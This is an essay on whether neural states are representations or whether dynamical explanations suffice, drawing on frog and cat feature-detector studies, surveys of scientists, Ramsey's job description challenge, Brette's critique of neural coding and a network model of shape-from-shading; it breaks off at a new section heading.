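# Representational and Dynamical Explanations of Behaviour: From Feature Detectors to Artificial Networks

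## Representations, dynamics and what counts as explaining behaviour

Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists usually explain an animal's behaviour by states inside it that stand for things outside it. In these representational explanations, a pattern of brain activity stands for a place, a face or a planned movement, and the animal acts on that pattern. A dynamical explanation instead uses equations or laws for how a system's state changes over time, and it often treats brain, body and surroundings as one system. Since the 1980s, a minority of psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued that dynamical explanations can account for much or all of behaviour, and that experimenters read representations into their data. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, because engineers also speak of the representations inside them.

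### One fly, two explanations

A fruit fly in a hot place soon moves away. Its brain contains thermosensors, neurons whose activity rises and falls with the surrounding temperature. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, uses them as a test case for what should count as a representation. Their activity is an internal state, a neutral term for anything measurable inside a system that may or may not represent something.

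On the representational account, the activity of the fly's thermosensors stands for the temperature. Downstream circuits use this activity as a temperature reading and steer the fly away when the reading is high. The account also explains mistakes. If an experimenter excited the thermosensors in a cool chamber and the fly fled, the explanation would be that its brain represented the chamber as hot.

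The dynamical account starts from the loop between fly and chamber. Let x be the fly's position along a chamber that gets steadily warmer as x increases, T(x) the temperature at that position, T₀ the temperature at which the fly settles, and n the activity of the thermosensors, in the same units as temperature. With positive constants a and b, a cartoon of the fly (real ones turn, pause and wander) is

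dn/dt = a(T(x) − n),  dx/dt = −b(n − T₀)

The left-hand equation makes the activity n drift towards the local temperature. The right-hand one moves the fly towards the cool end when n exceeds T₀ and towards the warm end when n falls below it. The system's state space is the plane with n on one axis and x on the other. Each point in the plane is one complete state, and the fly's history is a path through it. All paths lead to the point where n and T(x) both equal T₀. This point is an attractor because a fly pushed away from it comes back, overshooting a little if its thermosensors respond slowly. The equations are also coupled. The fly's position appears in the equation for its neural activity, and that activity appears in the equation for its position, so we can't work out how either changes without the other.

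A defender of representations can accept all of this. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, hold that neural representations are states of dynamical systems that are typically tightly coupled with a body and its environment. The variable n is still in the middle of the loop and tracks temperature. The remaining dispute is over whether calling n a representation explains anything that the equations leave out.

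For the fly, perhaps it explains nothing further, since everything that matters to the behaviour is present at the sensors. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) grant that the dynamics of agent and environment might suffice in such cases. They are more doubtful about abilities that philosophers call "representation-hungry", which depend on things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. For example, place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location, and researchers interpret some of their activity as imagined routes that a mouse has never run. No current stimulus corresponds to such a route, so the animal cannot be coupled to it.

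### Information, usefulness, format and use

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects that the word can involve, and a rat looking for food in a maze illustrates them.

An internal state *carries information* about a feature of the world when the two are statistically dependent. The information is *useful* when it bears on what the animal is trying to do. Fine detail about the texture of the maze walls is useless to a rat that is solving the maze, but becomes useful if the rat looks for a place to climb out. The information has a *usable format* when later stages of processing could plausibly extract it. The signals that leave the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the object's identity becomes easy to extract only after further processing. Finally, the system *actually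 uses* the state when the state has a causal effect on later processing or on behaviour, which can fail to happen even if the state carries useful information in a usable format.

Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking about representation from these aspects. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. By this very low standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and the activity in any layer of an artificial network represents the network's input. At Level 2, the state must be a candidate for use, with information relevant to the system's goals, a format the system could use, or both. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state. Suppose a monkey has to judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many of its neurons carry information that might help, about the direction of single dots or small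 clusters. At Level 3, only the states that contribute to the judgement count as representations.

Baker and colleagues argue that no level is more correct than another, since each suits some kind of research. That seems to describe several sciences accurately. But Level 3 is the one that matters for explaining behaviour, because a state that nothing uses cannot be part of why an animal did what it did.

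The levels also differ in method. To *decode* a property of the world from internal states, a researcher records the states, fits a function that predicts the property from them, and tests the function on new recordings. The function is often a weighted sum of the recorded activities, and in work on artificial networks it is called a probe. Accurate predictions show that the states contain information about the property in a format that this kind of function can extract. The brain may not use that information, and Baker and colleagues cite experimental evidence that some decodable information has no causal effect. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes the internal state directly, by stimulating, silencing or editing it, and then observes the behaviour.

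Interventions also have limits, because they often affect a whole region at once and can disrupt behaviour for reasons unrelated to what a state represents. Baker and colleagues compare a stroke that disturbs a frog's hunting with stimulation of exactly the right neurons, which might make the frog hallucinate a worm and strike at it. Both would show that the tissue matters, but only the strike at an absent worm would fit the idea that the tissue represents prey.

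### Why correlation is too little

The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the human temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. People also see faces in electrical sockets. Baker and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a socket drives this region exactly as a real face does, although the brain-imaging study that supplied their pictures found some difference. It would then be natural to say that the region misrepresents the socket as a face.

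Level 1 does not allow that verdict. The activity correlates well with the presence of a face or a face-like object, and it represents that correctly. Level 1 counts whatever activates the region as part of what the region represents, so the region can never misrepresent anything.

What a neural representation is about remains indefinite. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) recounts how the label "face area" was challenged after Gauthier and colleagues found in 1999 that the region also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird-watchers. Perhaps the region handles whatever a person has learned to distinguish finely, and faces are simply the case in which everybody is an expert. Researchers can distinguish between such possibilities with a statistical model that estimates how much each feature helps predict the region's activity. But as Poldrack points out, the model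 covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

Level 2 makes room for error again, but only by assuming what the region's task is. If the task is to identify other people, responding to a socket is a failure, but it is the scientist who has decided on that task. At Level 3, the evidence comes from effects. When a person greets the socket or grasps at thin air, some internal state has produced behaviour that would have been appropriate had a face or an object been there. Such evidence exists for the face area, since electrical stimulation there produces face-like experiences and damage impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Even this evidence does not completely determine what a state represents. The neurons behind a frog's strike at its prey have a known causal role, yet philosophers still argue over whether they signal food or small moving things.

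### The job description challenge

Morgan thinks that if a physiologist claimed that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would listen to the details about hormones and filtering units and then ask why anyone should call that representing. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks the same question of cognitive science and calls it the job description challenge. A theory that posits representations must explain how a physical state comes to function as one, and how the state's content matters to what it does. Philosophers had mostly taken for granted that something is a representation and asked what gives it its content.

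Ramsey mainly criticises what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably triggers it. Many things meet this standard without representing anything. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) restates the point using the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections, though nobody supposes that its job is to represent them. Morgan adds the example of an automatic tap, whose infrared sensor turns the water on when hands appear, just as a handle does when somebody turns it. Saying that the sensor "recognises" hands adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey concludes that receptors are better described as "relay circuits or causal mediators".

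The philosopher Fred Dretske required more than reliable triggering. He proposed that a state represents a condition when evolution or learning has given the state its role in controlling behaviour *because* it responds to that condition. But it is possible to exploit a reliable dependence without using it as information, as Ramsey illustrates with a tree. A gardener may plant the tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. This exploits the way the shadow depends on the sun, but the gardener gets only shade from it. Somebody else might use the same shadow to tell the time, and then it does represent the sun's position.

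Ramsey does accept map-like representations, which work because they share the structure of what they stand for. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward along an S-shaped road, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels. The match between groove and road explains why the car stays on the road, and a differently shaped groove would steer it off. Ramsey finds such representations in classical theories of cognition, which describe thinking as the manipulation of symbols in an inner model. He denies that most theories built on neural networks, biological or artificial, contain them.

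Morgan replies that map-like representations and receptors cannot be kept apart. The groove is map-like because relations among its parts preserve relations among parts of the road. But the activity of a fly's thermosensors preserves relations too, because the hotter the place, the higher the activity. That activity also depends causally on the temperature and guides the fly with respect to it. A receptor that varies by degrees therefore passes every test that the groove passes, and Morgan thinks the argument extends to receptors that are merely on or off. He does not take this as a point in favour of representations, because plants have structures of this kind too, so in his view they cannot be what is special about minds. Map-like representations look more impressive than receptors only because people tacitly picture the models used in memory and imagination, which work when the thing they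 model is absent.

This seems to me the most useful objection to Ramsey, though it leaves a practical difference standing.

The groove holds the shape of the whole road before the car reaches the first bend, whereas a thermosensor only tracks the current temperature. Morgan also reports a case in which a map-like representation is described in dynamical terms. In models of how the brain holds the eyes still, a network of neurons has a line of stable states instead of a single attractor point, and its position along that line tracks eye position. The philosopher Oron Shagrir calls this a map-like representation because the network's state space mirrors the space of eye positions. On that reading, an attractor can be a representation, so finding one is not yet evidence for either side of the debate.

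Another reply defends receptors by experiment. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that a sensory state with a single fixed output can still function as a representation, and that one can test for this by intervening on the information the state conveys while leaving its causal role alone. For the fly, this would mean breaking the link between the thermosensors and the real temperature without changing how the thermosensors affect its movements. If the fly then fails to escape the heat, its success depended on the information. But an automatic tap would pass the same test, since it too becomes useless once its sensor stops tracking hands. Ramsey already grants that receptors are useful because they are reliable, so the experiment alone will not persuade him.

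Some philosophers instead reject Ramsey's standard. Ward cites Robert Rupert, who argues that a theoretical term in science need not match the everyday notion of a representation, as Ramsey requires. Poldrack thinks that states in brains and artificial networks meet the standard anyway. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. He argues that no system could memorise a response to each, so any system that copes with the world must have internal states that reflect the world's structure. This is a good reason to expect such states, but Ramsey and Morgan dispute whether they thereby do the job of representing.

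### Three claims that critics run together

"The brain does not represent the world" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The most radical claim is that there are no representations and that a mature science of behaviour will do without them. Thomson and Piccinini attribute this view to several advocates of robotics and dynamical systems, including Tim van Gelder, whose model case was the governor that steadies a steam engine's speed. To support the claim, a critic needs dynamical explanations that extend to planning and imagination, beyond the simple sensorimotor skills where Morgan thought such explanations had done best.

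A more moderate critic accepts that internal states exist and that scientists sort them by what they seem to be about, but denies that this content explains anything. On this view, the causal explanation would work just as well without the labels. We can test this by asking whether the content lets us predict or understand something, such as a pattern of errors, that we would miss with the causal explanation alone.

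One can also believe in representations but distrust the methods used to find them. Tuning (the way a neuron's response varies with a stimulus) and decoding may pick out states that the animal never uses, or attach the wrong content to states that it does use. Interventions can expose individual mistakes of this kind without undermining the general idea of representation. Ramsey partly shares this position. He treats whether the brain uses representations as an open empirical question, and he objects that many current theories apply the word to states that don't represent anything.

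Thomson and Piccinini answer all of these critics with experimental evidence. On their account, a sensory signal counts as a representation only if it carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a range of similar signals that map systematically onto a range of similar external states, and is used by the system to guide behaviour. A motor signal must correlate with a future state of the body or surroundings and cause the movements that bring that state about, with a similar mapping between signals and outcomes. They argue that experimenters have shown all this many times, and that neural representations are therefore as real as neurons. Their criteria are much stricter than correlation alone, but someone who shares Ramsey's doubts about Dretske can still reply that a reliable receptor would meet them.

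### What researchers mean by the word

Two surveys have asked scientists about the notion of representation. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) wrote to 266 researchers who had published studies on place cells or on the statistical analysis of brain-imaging patterns, and 102 answered. Their definitions varied, but he thought most would accept that a representation is, at minimum, a pattern of neural activity that stands for some feature of the environment in the brain's internal workings. Respondents did not much mind whether the pattern belonged to a single cell or a large network, and one wrote, "We don't know how the brain represents."

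In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked people to apply the concept of representation to cases rather than define it. They analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers among the 736 people who completed the survey. Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures such as faces and houses. After each one, they rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, responded to it, processed it or carried information about it.

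A very large majority said that cognition involves representations. Faced with particular brain activity, however, neuroscientists and psychologists were happy to say that it responded to the stimulus or processed it, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. Nor did the average hide two opposed camps, since the answers clustered around the middle. Favela and Machery also varied or probed the details:

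| What the description varied or probed | Effect on "represents" or its error counterpart |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no significant effect among neuroscientists |
| The area stands alone, or feeds a wider network for recognising faces | No detectable effect |
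| A face-responsive area responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this misrepresentation |

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and suggest that scientists reform it or give it up. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*, Machery explained the result about errors by distinguishing signs from representations. Smoke is a sign of fire and cannot misrepresent it, while a map can misrepresent a city. Neuroscientists seem to use one word for both.

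The philosopher Rosa Cao, another guest, does not accept this reading of the results. As the host summarised her published reply, researchers can use the word "represents" confidently in various ways that the survey did not capture. Some of the results fit this reply. The descriptions mostly reported that activity went along with a stimulus, which is Level 1 evidence, so a scientist who reserves the word for states that the brain uses ought to hesitate. Such a scientist would also refuse to speak of misrepresentation, having never agreed that there was a representation. The result for the wider network fits less well. A scientist waiting for evidence of use should have become readier to say "represents" after reading that the area contributed to recognising faces, but the survey detected no such shift. However, participants learned of that contribution from a few words and two diagrams, with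 no evidence from an intervention.

At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place a sticker showing the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The poll was informal, and the answers varied widely. Some visitors thought about representations in terms of use but published on usable information, while others thought in terms of usable information but published on information alone. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought.

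## Feature detectors in the frog's eye and the cat's cortex

When neuroscientists say that a cell represents something, their evidence is usually its tuning. They show an animal many stimuli, find the one that makes the cell fire most, and name the cell after it. They call the cell a feature detector when they assume that its job is to signal that one thing. The practice took shape in the 1950s with recordings from frogs and cats, and the experimenters were unusually open about how they chose their stimuli and named the cells.

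### Four kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve

A frog's retina has about a million light receptors but half a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. In the 1930s the physiologist Keffer Hartline shone small spots of light on the retina and found that some ganglion cells fire when a spot appears, some when it disappears, and some, called on-off cells, at both moments. The area in which a spot affects a cell is the cell's receptive field. Horace Barlow then used two lights at once and reported in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953) that a light at the edge of an on-off cell's field weakens its response to a spot in the middle. The cell therefore responds to differences in brightness within its field and is very sensitive to movement. A fly two inches away would fill that field, and Barlow suggested that on-off cells work as fly detectors.

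Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) argued in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that results obtained with spots could be true and still mislead. A spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and the cell might be responding to any of these. They laid each frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth to keep it still, and put a fine electrode into the optic nerve or the tectum, the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They set a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across around the eye, and moved objects over its inner surface with a magnet held outside. The plan was to show the frog as wide a range of things as possible, including things it would eat or flee from, and look for what the effective stimuli had in common.

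Almost every fibre belonged to one of four types, and dimming the light about 300-fold made little difference to any of them. (For scale, a thumb at arm's length covers about 2° of the visual field.)

| Type of fibre | What makes it fire | Approximate width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detector | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, moving or at rest | 2° |
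| Net convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline that moves against the background | 7° in a typical example |
| Moving-edge detector (the on-off cells) | Any edge in motion, with more firing at higher speeds | 12° |
| Net dimming detector (the off cells) | A fall in brightness, above all near the centre | 15° |

The convexity detectors impressed the experimenters most. A convexity fibre did not respond when they waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The fibre kept firing after an object stopped inside its receptive field, until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently.

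This fits how frogs feed. A frog leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, and it will starve if the food around it doesn't move. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", but their general rule was to name each fibre after the quality that excites it most. They took the fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus contains. They compared the eye with a man who reports clouds to a weather station. Anyone who tried to learn his code by flashing lights at him would fail, because his code describes kinds of cloud.

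### Oriented lines in the cat's cortex

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the primary visual cortex of cats, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that they started with the spots and rings that had worked in the retina, and that for about a month the cells did not respond. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours. After three or four fruitless hours, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their projector when the cell began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations.

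Over the next few years they classified the cortical cells. The receptive field of a *simple* cell consists of parallel strips. Light in some strips raises the cell's firing and light in others lowers it, so the cell responds best to a bar or edge lined up exactly with the strips. Uniform light over the whole field has no effect, because excitation and inhibition cancel. A *complex* cell also prefers one orientation, but the line can lie anywhere in its field, and a moving line usually works better than a still one. Some cells are also *end-stopped*, meaning their response falls off when the line becomes too long.

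Hubel and Wiesel proposed wiring that would produce these properties in stages. A simple cell might receive signals from a row of cells with small round fields, and a complex cell from many simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. Hubel and Wiesel first thought end-stopped cells formed a further stage and called them hypercomplex. That ranking did not last, because the physiologist Dreher later found end-stopped cells that otherwise resembled simple ones. Hubel acknowledged in his lecture that nobody yet knew the exact connections behind orientation tuning.

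### Barlow's neuron doctrine and grandmother cells

In *Single units and sensation* (1972), Barlow turned results like these into a doctrine about perception. He proposed that our perceptions correspond to the activity of a small selection of cells high in the sensory pathways. Each cell stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those we name with a word, and the faster the cell fires, the more certain it is that the pattern is present. He also thought that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.

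At the extreme, one cell would stand for one person. Jerome Lettvin had mocked this idea in a lecture around 1969 with a story about a surgeon who removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother. "Grandmother cell" became the standard name for the idea. Barlow's view was less extreme, since he held that several cells are active for any one percept. He compared these cells to a college of cardinals and contrasted them with a single "pontifical" cell that represents everything.

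Researchers later found something close to a grandmother cell. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy, Kreiman and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to the other people, animals and buildings the patient saw. But in a later session, the same cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

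### The best stimulus among those tried

The reasoning behind Barlow's doctrine also supports many more modest claims in neuroscience. It has three steps, each of which can fail. A cell responds best to X, so it detects X. It detects X, so it represents X. It represents X, so its firing explains how the animal perceives X or why the animal acts as it does.

Even the premise is less certain than it sounds, because an experimenter learns only which of the tested stimuli worked best. Kudrow's photograph might never have been shown. Hubel and Wiesel discovered orientation tuning through the edge of a glass slide, though they had not meant to show anything straight. Lettvin and colleagues had already raised the same objection to using spots of light, and they knew that it applied to their own objects too. They wrote that isolating the effect of curvature would require testing at least every configuration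 of three spots, moving in a great variety of ways. They thought this hardly possible and preferred to describe each fibre by the quality it seemed to detect.

The choice of cells matters as well as the choice of stimuli. An experimenter who advances an electrode until something responds to a bar will collect cells that respond to bars. In his earlier recordings from waking cats, Hubel found many cells in visual cortex that he could not influence at all.

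Imaging methods that record from hundreds of cells at once, responsive or not, have since shown how large this remainder can be. *A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization of the mouse visual cortex* (2020), by de Vries, Lecoq, Buice and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle, covers nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 awake mice, which watched gratings, sparse patterns of dots, photographs and film clips. In the textbook model, a visual neuron is a filter for lines of a certain orientation and spacing, so it should respond to such lines in both gratings and photographs. By the institute's count, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons behaved this way. About a third did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and this group was larger in the areas further from the eye. The rest responded reliably to something, but more selectively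 than the model predicts.

These figures don't refute Hubel and Wiesel, who studied cats rather than mice. Most of the six areas surveyed also lie beyond the primary visual cortex. The researchers inferred firing from the glow of a calcium indicator, which can miss isolated spikes, and the mice had no task to perform. But the survey does undermine the assumption that the neatly tuned cells in textbooks are typical. A neuron that responds to none of these stimuli might respond to something the researchers didn't show, or to what the mouse is doing, or it might have no preferred feature at all.

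### One response, many descriptions

Suppose that the experimenter has found the best stimulus. The cell still responds to other things, and its firing rate alone does not distinguish them. In a toy version of a simple cell, the receptive field has three parallel strips with brightness *l* on the left, *m* in the middle and *r* on the right. The cell's response is

R = 2*m* − *l* − *r*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here is what the cell does with five patterns:

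| Pattern | *l*, *m*, *r* | R |
|---|---|---|
| Even light | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Bright bar | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Edge | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Texture of bright dots, denser in the middle | 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 |
| Smooth bulge, brightest along its ridge | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 |

The bar produces the largest response, so naming the cell after its best stimulus makes it a bar detector. But a grating of bright and dark stripes would drive it equally well, since the grating looks the same as the bar within the three strips. A response of 1 could come from an edge, a texture, a curved surface or a bar at half the contrast. The label "bar detector" is therefore questionable, because this cell's response alone can't distinguish a faint bar from a strong edge.

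In *Responses of striate cortex cells to grating and checkerboard patterns* (1979), De Valois, De Valois and Yund used checkerboards to compare two descriptions of cells in the visual cortex, as edge detectors and as filters for stripes of a certain width. A checkerboard's edges run along the sides of its squares, but if one breaks the pattern down mathematically into stripes of different widths, the strongest stripes run along the diagonals. Cells in cats and monkeys responded when the diagonals lay at the cells' preferred orientation, and not when the edges did. An edge detector would have done the opposite. The filter description is therefore a better description of these cells, since it predicts their responses to a pattern that neither description was based on.

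The frog's fibres raise the same problem. A "bug perceiver" and a detector of small, dark, convex outlines would respond alike to most of the objects in the hemisphere, but Lettvin and colleagues reported two cases in which they would respond differently, and in both the fibre responded to outline and contrast. A dark square wider than the receptive field produced a good response if it entered corner first, although a large square looks nothing like a bug. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response, so the fibre would barely respond to a pale moth on dark soil.

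Barlow's fly detectors were the on-off cells. Lettvin and colleagues identified these cells with their moving-edge detectors, but gave almost the same role as Barlow's fly detectors to a different type of fibre. Both proposals relied on a match between tuning and something that frogs eat. Perhaps both types help the frog to catch flies, but tuning alone can't show what each contributes.

The brain can resolve a single cell's ambiguity by comparing the responses of many cells. If a neighbouring cell is tuned to a different orientation, a faint vertical line and a strong tilted one will produce different ratios of responses in the two cells. Most neuroscientists now think that populations of cells signal features jointly. This view is consistent with the idea that the brain has information about edges, but not with Barlow's claim that single neurons signal it.

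### Bar detectors in a network that never saw a bar

Even a correct description of what makes a cell respond does not establish what the cell contributes. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski showed this in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), using an artificial network whose task they had chosen. The network had to recover the curvature of a surface from its shading, such as the gradual change in brightness that makes a ball look round in a photograph.

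The network's input units had small round receptive fields like those of cells in the retina. They fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units meant to signal how strongly the surface curved and in which direction. The training images showed smooth bumps and hollows under varying light. After each image, a learning algorithm compared the output with the correct answer and slightly adjusted the strength of every connection to reduce the error, without any preset rule for what the hidden units should respond to.

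Once the network was trained, Lehky and Sejnowski mapped the receptive fields of its hidden units as a physiologist would. Many had strips of excitation and inhibition side by side, much like those of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Anyone who had found such units in a cat would have called them bar or edge detectors, but the network had learned from smooth surfaces that contained neither bars nor edges. As the toy cell above shows, a cell with such strips responds strongly to a bar but also responds to the gradual rise and fall of brightness over a bulge.

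Lehky and Sejnowski had to look at a hidden unit's outgoing connections, which they called its *projective field*, to find out what the unit did for the network. Some hidden units mainly helped the output layer signal the direction in which the surface curved, and others helped it distinguish bumps from hollows, a difference that could not be seen in their receptive fields.

The result shows that the tuning of simple cells in the cat is compatible with computing curvature as well as with detecting edges, and that recordings of inputs and responses are not enough to distinguish the two. It does not show that the cells compute curvature, nor does it support critics of representation in general. By the stricter standard of the previous section, on which a system must use a state for it to count as a representation, some of the hidden units arguably represent aspects of curvature, but their content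 cannot be inferred from the stimulus they respond to most strongly.

### From the cell to the animal

The early experiments gave the least support to the last inference, from representation to perception or action. The frogs lay still on cork, and the cats were anaesthetised and paralysed. No animal struck at a fly or reported a line while its cells fired, so nobody could check whether a frog missed a fly when its cells failed to respond.

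In the frog, too, there were further stages between the optic nerve and the strike. In the deeper half of the tectum, Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the brain's own cells, none of which behaved like the optic fibres that ended above them. Their smallest receptive fields were more than 30° wide. A signal about a small dark object is turned into a leap at this stage or later, but the label "bug perceiver" makes it sound as if the eye has already done this. Some tectal cells also sent fibres back to the retina, which apparently had some effect on the ganglion cells' sensitivity.

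### Brette's argument against "coding"

The cloud-watcher in his weather station is one version of the view that the senses send coded messages, which the brain reads. The French theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette challenged this view in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018). He argued that talk of neural codes conflates correspondence (the cell's activity varies with some property of the stimulus), representation (the activity stands for that property within the brain) and causation (the activity produces perception and behaviour by carrying the message onward). A tuning curve establishes only correspondence, but calling the activity a "code" implies the other two as well.

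He thinks that even the correspondence is weaker than it looks. It holds only while the experimenter keeps everything else fixed, and the spike count does not show what was fixed, as with the faint bar and the strong edge. As for representation, a code means something only to a reader who already knows what its symbols refer to. The experimenter knows which stimulus was on the screen, but the animal has only its own neural activity and has to learn about the world from how its sensations change as it acts. Finally, an experimenter counts spikes over a chosen period, whereas the spikes themselves are brief events in a system where effects feed back on their causes.

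Many neuroscientists and philosophers published replies. Reeke (2019) thought Brette had not gone far enough. He argued that a code implies an algorithm that works on signals without regard to their meaning, and he denied that brains contain algorithms. Most commentators accepted that neuroscientists often misuse the coding metaphor, and several shared Brette's deeper doubts about it, but others defended codes in some form. Brette (2019) quoted and answered their arguments in *Neural coding*.

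Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is the set of rules that relates events in the world to neural activity. This definition makes the existence of codes uncontroversial, but it is too broad. The heart's pacemaker cells fire faster when a person runs faster, yet Schultz and Gava did not want to say that the heart encodes running speed. Brette took their reluctance as evidence that they, like everyone else, mean more by "code" than a correspondence.

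De-Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers pay too much attention to what an experimenter can decode, and wanted them to ask what the brain itself could decode. Brette replied that "decode" has a literal meaning only for the experimenter, who turns spikes back into a description of the stimulus. No part of the brain does that, because its output is more neural activity or a movement. Brette is right about the word, but De-Wit and colleagues can restate their proposal without it, by asking which differences in a cell's activity cause differences in later cells and in behaviour.

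Lehky and Sereno later suggested that meaning might come from relations within a population of cells. If the responses to two shapes resemble each other more than either resembles the response to a third, the pattern of similarities could mirror the similarities among the shapes, without anyone having to label single cells. Brette answered that the responses have these relations without representing them, and that it takes an observer to notice them. This seems too quick, because what matters is whether the relations guide what the system does next. Map-like representations, such as the groove that steers Ramsey's toy car, work through relations that they merely have, and no part of the car needs to notice them.

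In the exchange over causation, Huetz and colleagues pointed out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds, and Jones and Kording wanted correlations backed by interventions. Brette does not doubt that neural activity has effects, but he thinks that a collection of single effects can misdescribe a system. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Any one employee who starts arriving earlier will find a space, so observation and intervention both suggest that people fail to find a space because they arrive late. The boss concludes that everybody should get up earlier, but if they all do, two of them will still have nowhere to park.

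Barack and Jaegle replied that simple links between pairs of elements can form a circular system. Brette countered with three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn together, but the three are locked, and explaining why requires considering the whole arrangement. He made the same point about the stretch reflex, in which a sensory neuron fires when a muscle lengthens and excites a motor neuron that makes the muscle contract. Analysing this loop as a dynamical system with a stable resting point can explain how it settles without a code for muscle length.

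His most damaging example against the search for features comes from hearing. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by comparing the loudness at their two ears. Gauthier and colleagues had recommended that researchers work out what an animal has to compute and then look for neurons that encode the quantities involved. Physiologists had done this in the lateral superior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, and found neurons whose firing rose and fell with the difference in loudness. For decades these neurons were the standard example of the computation. Then Franken, Joris and Smith discovered in 2018 that experimenters had been recording from local cells. They had missed the neurons that send signals on to other areas, because those neurons fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. As with the hidden units, the right tuning was a poor guide to what the cells contributed.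 However, physiologists found the mistake by recording more carefully from identified cells, and a defender of coding could have made the same discovery.

### What defenders of feature detectors can still claim

Defenders can first point out that the types of fibre are real. Lettvin and colleagues found that each of the four types ends at its own depth in the tectum and forms a continuous map of the retina there. The four maps are aligned one above another. They then cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months. The fibres grew back to their old regions and the same four layers, which would not have happened if the four types were only the experimenters' way of classifying them.

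In the frog, the recordings also ruled out the natural pre-1959 assumption that the eye sends the brain a point-by-point copy of the image and leaves all the interpretation to later stages. Any explanation of how a frog catches flies has to start from the optic nerve's signals about edges, outlines and dimming, whether or not we call them representations. Dynamical explanations also need some description of tuning, because without one nobody can write down how an animal is coupled to its surroundings. In the equations for the fruit fly in its hot chamber, the term that made neural activity drift towards the local temperature was a simple description of this kind.

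Brette concedes more to the defenders than his titles suggest. He accepts that one can treat the optic nerve as a communication channel, because it is a bottleneck through which signals flow mostly in one direction. He also accepts that some behaviour calls for representation in a broad sense. A cat that hears a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second can turn its eyes to the source after the sound has gone, so it cannot be steering by feedback from the sound. He would rather describe what happens between the sound and the eye movement as a process than as a code, and he admits that this view raises more questions than it answers. The cat's behaviour requires something in the brain that depends on where the click came from, though this need not be a single neuron that stands for a single thing.

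If the convexity detectors guide the frog's strike, the frog should also make predictable mistakes. It should snap at anything that drives these cells, edible or not, and overlook food that doesn't. The first prediction fits what frogs do, since a dangled scrap of meat or almost any small moving object will fool them. A stronger test would be to make the cells fire with nothing in view and see whether the frog strikes, as if at the hallucinated worm that Baker and colleagues imagined. In 1959 nobody could selectively activate one type of cell to run this test.

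## What stimulating and silencing a fly's neurons shows

Experimenters were able to activate similarly tuned cells in monkeys early on and watch what the animal did, because such cells sit close together in part of the monkey's cortex and an electrode can excite them as a group. In fruit flies, geneticists can now switch a single type of neuron on or off while the animal walks about.

### Biasing a monkey's judgement of motion

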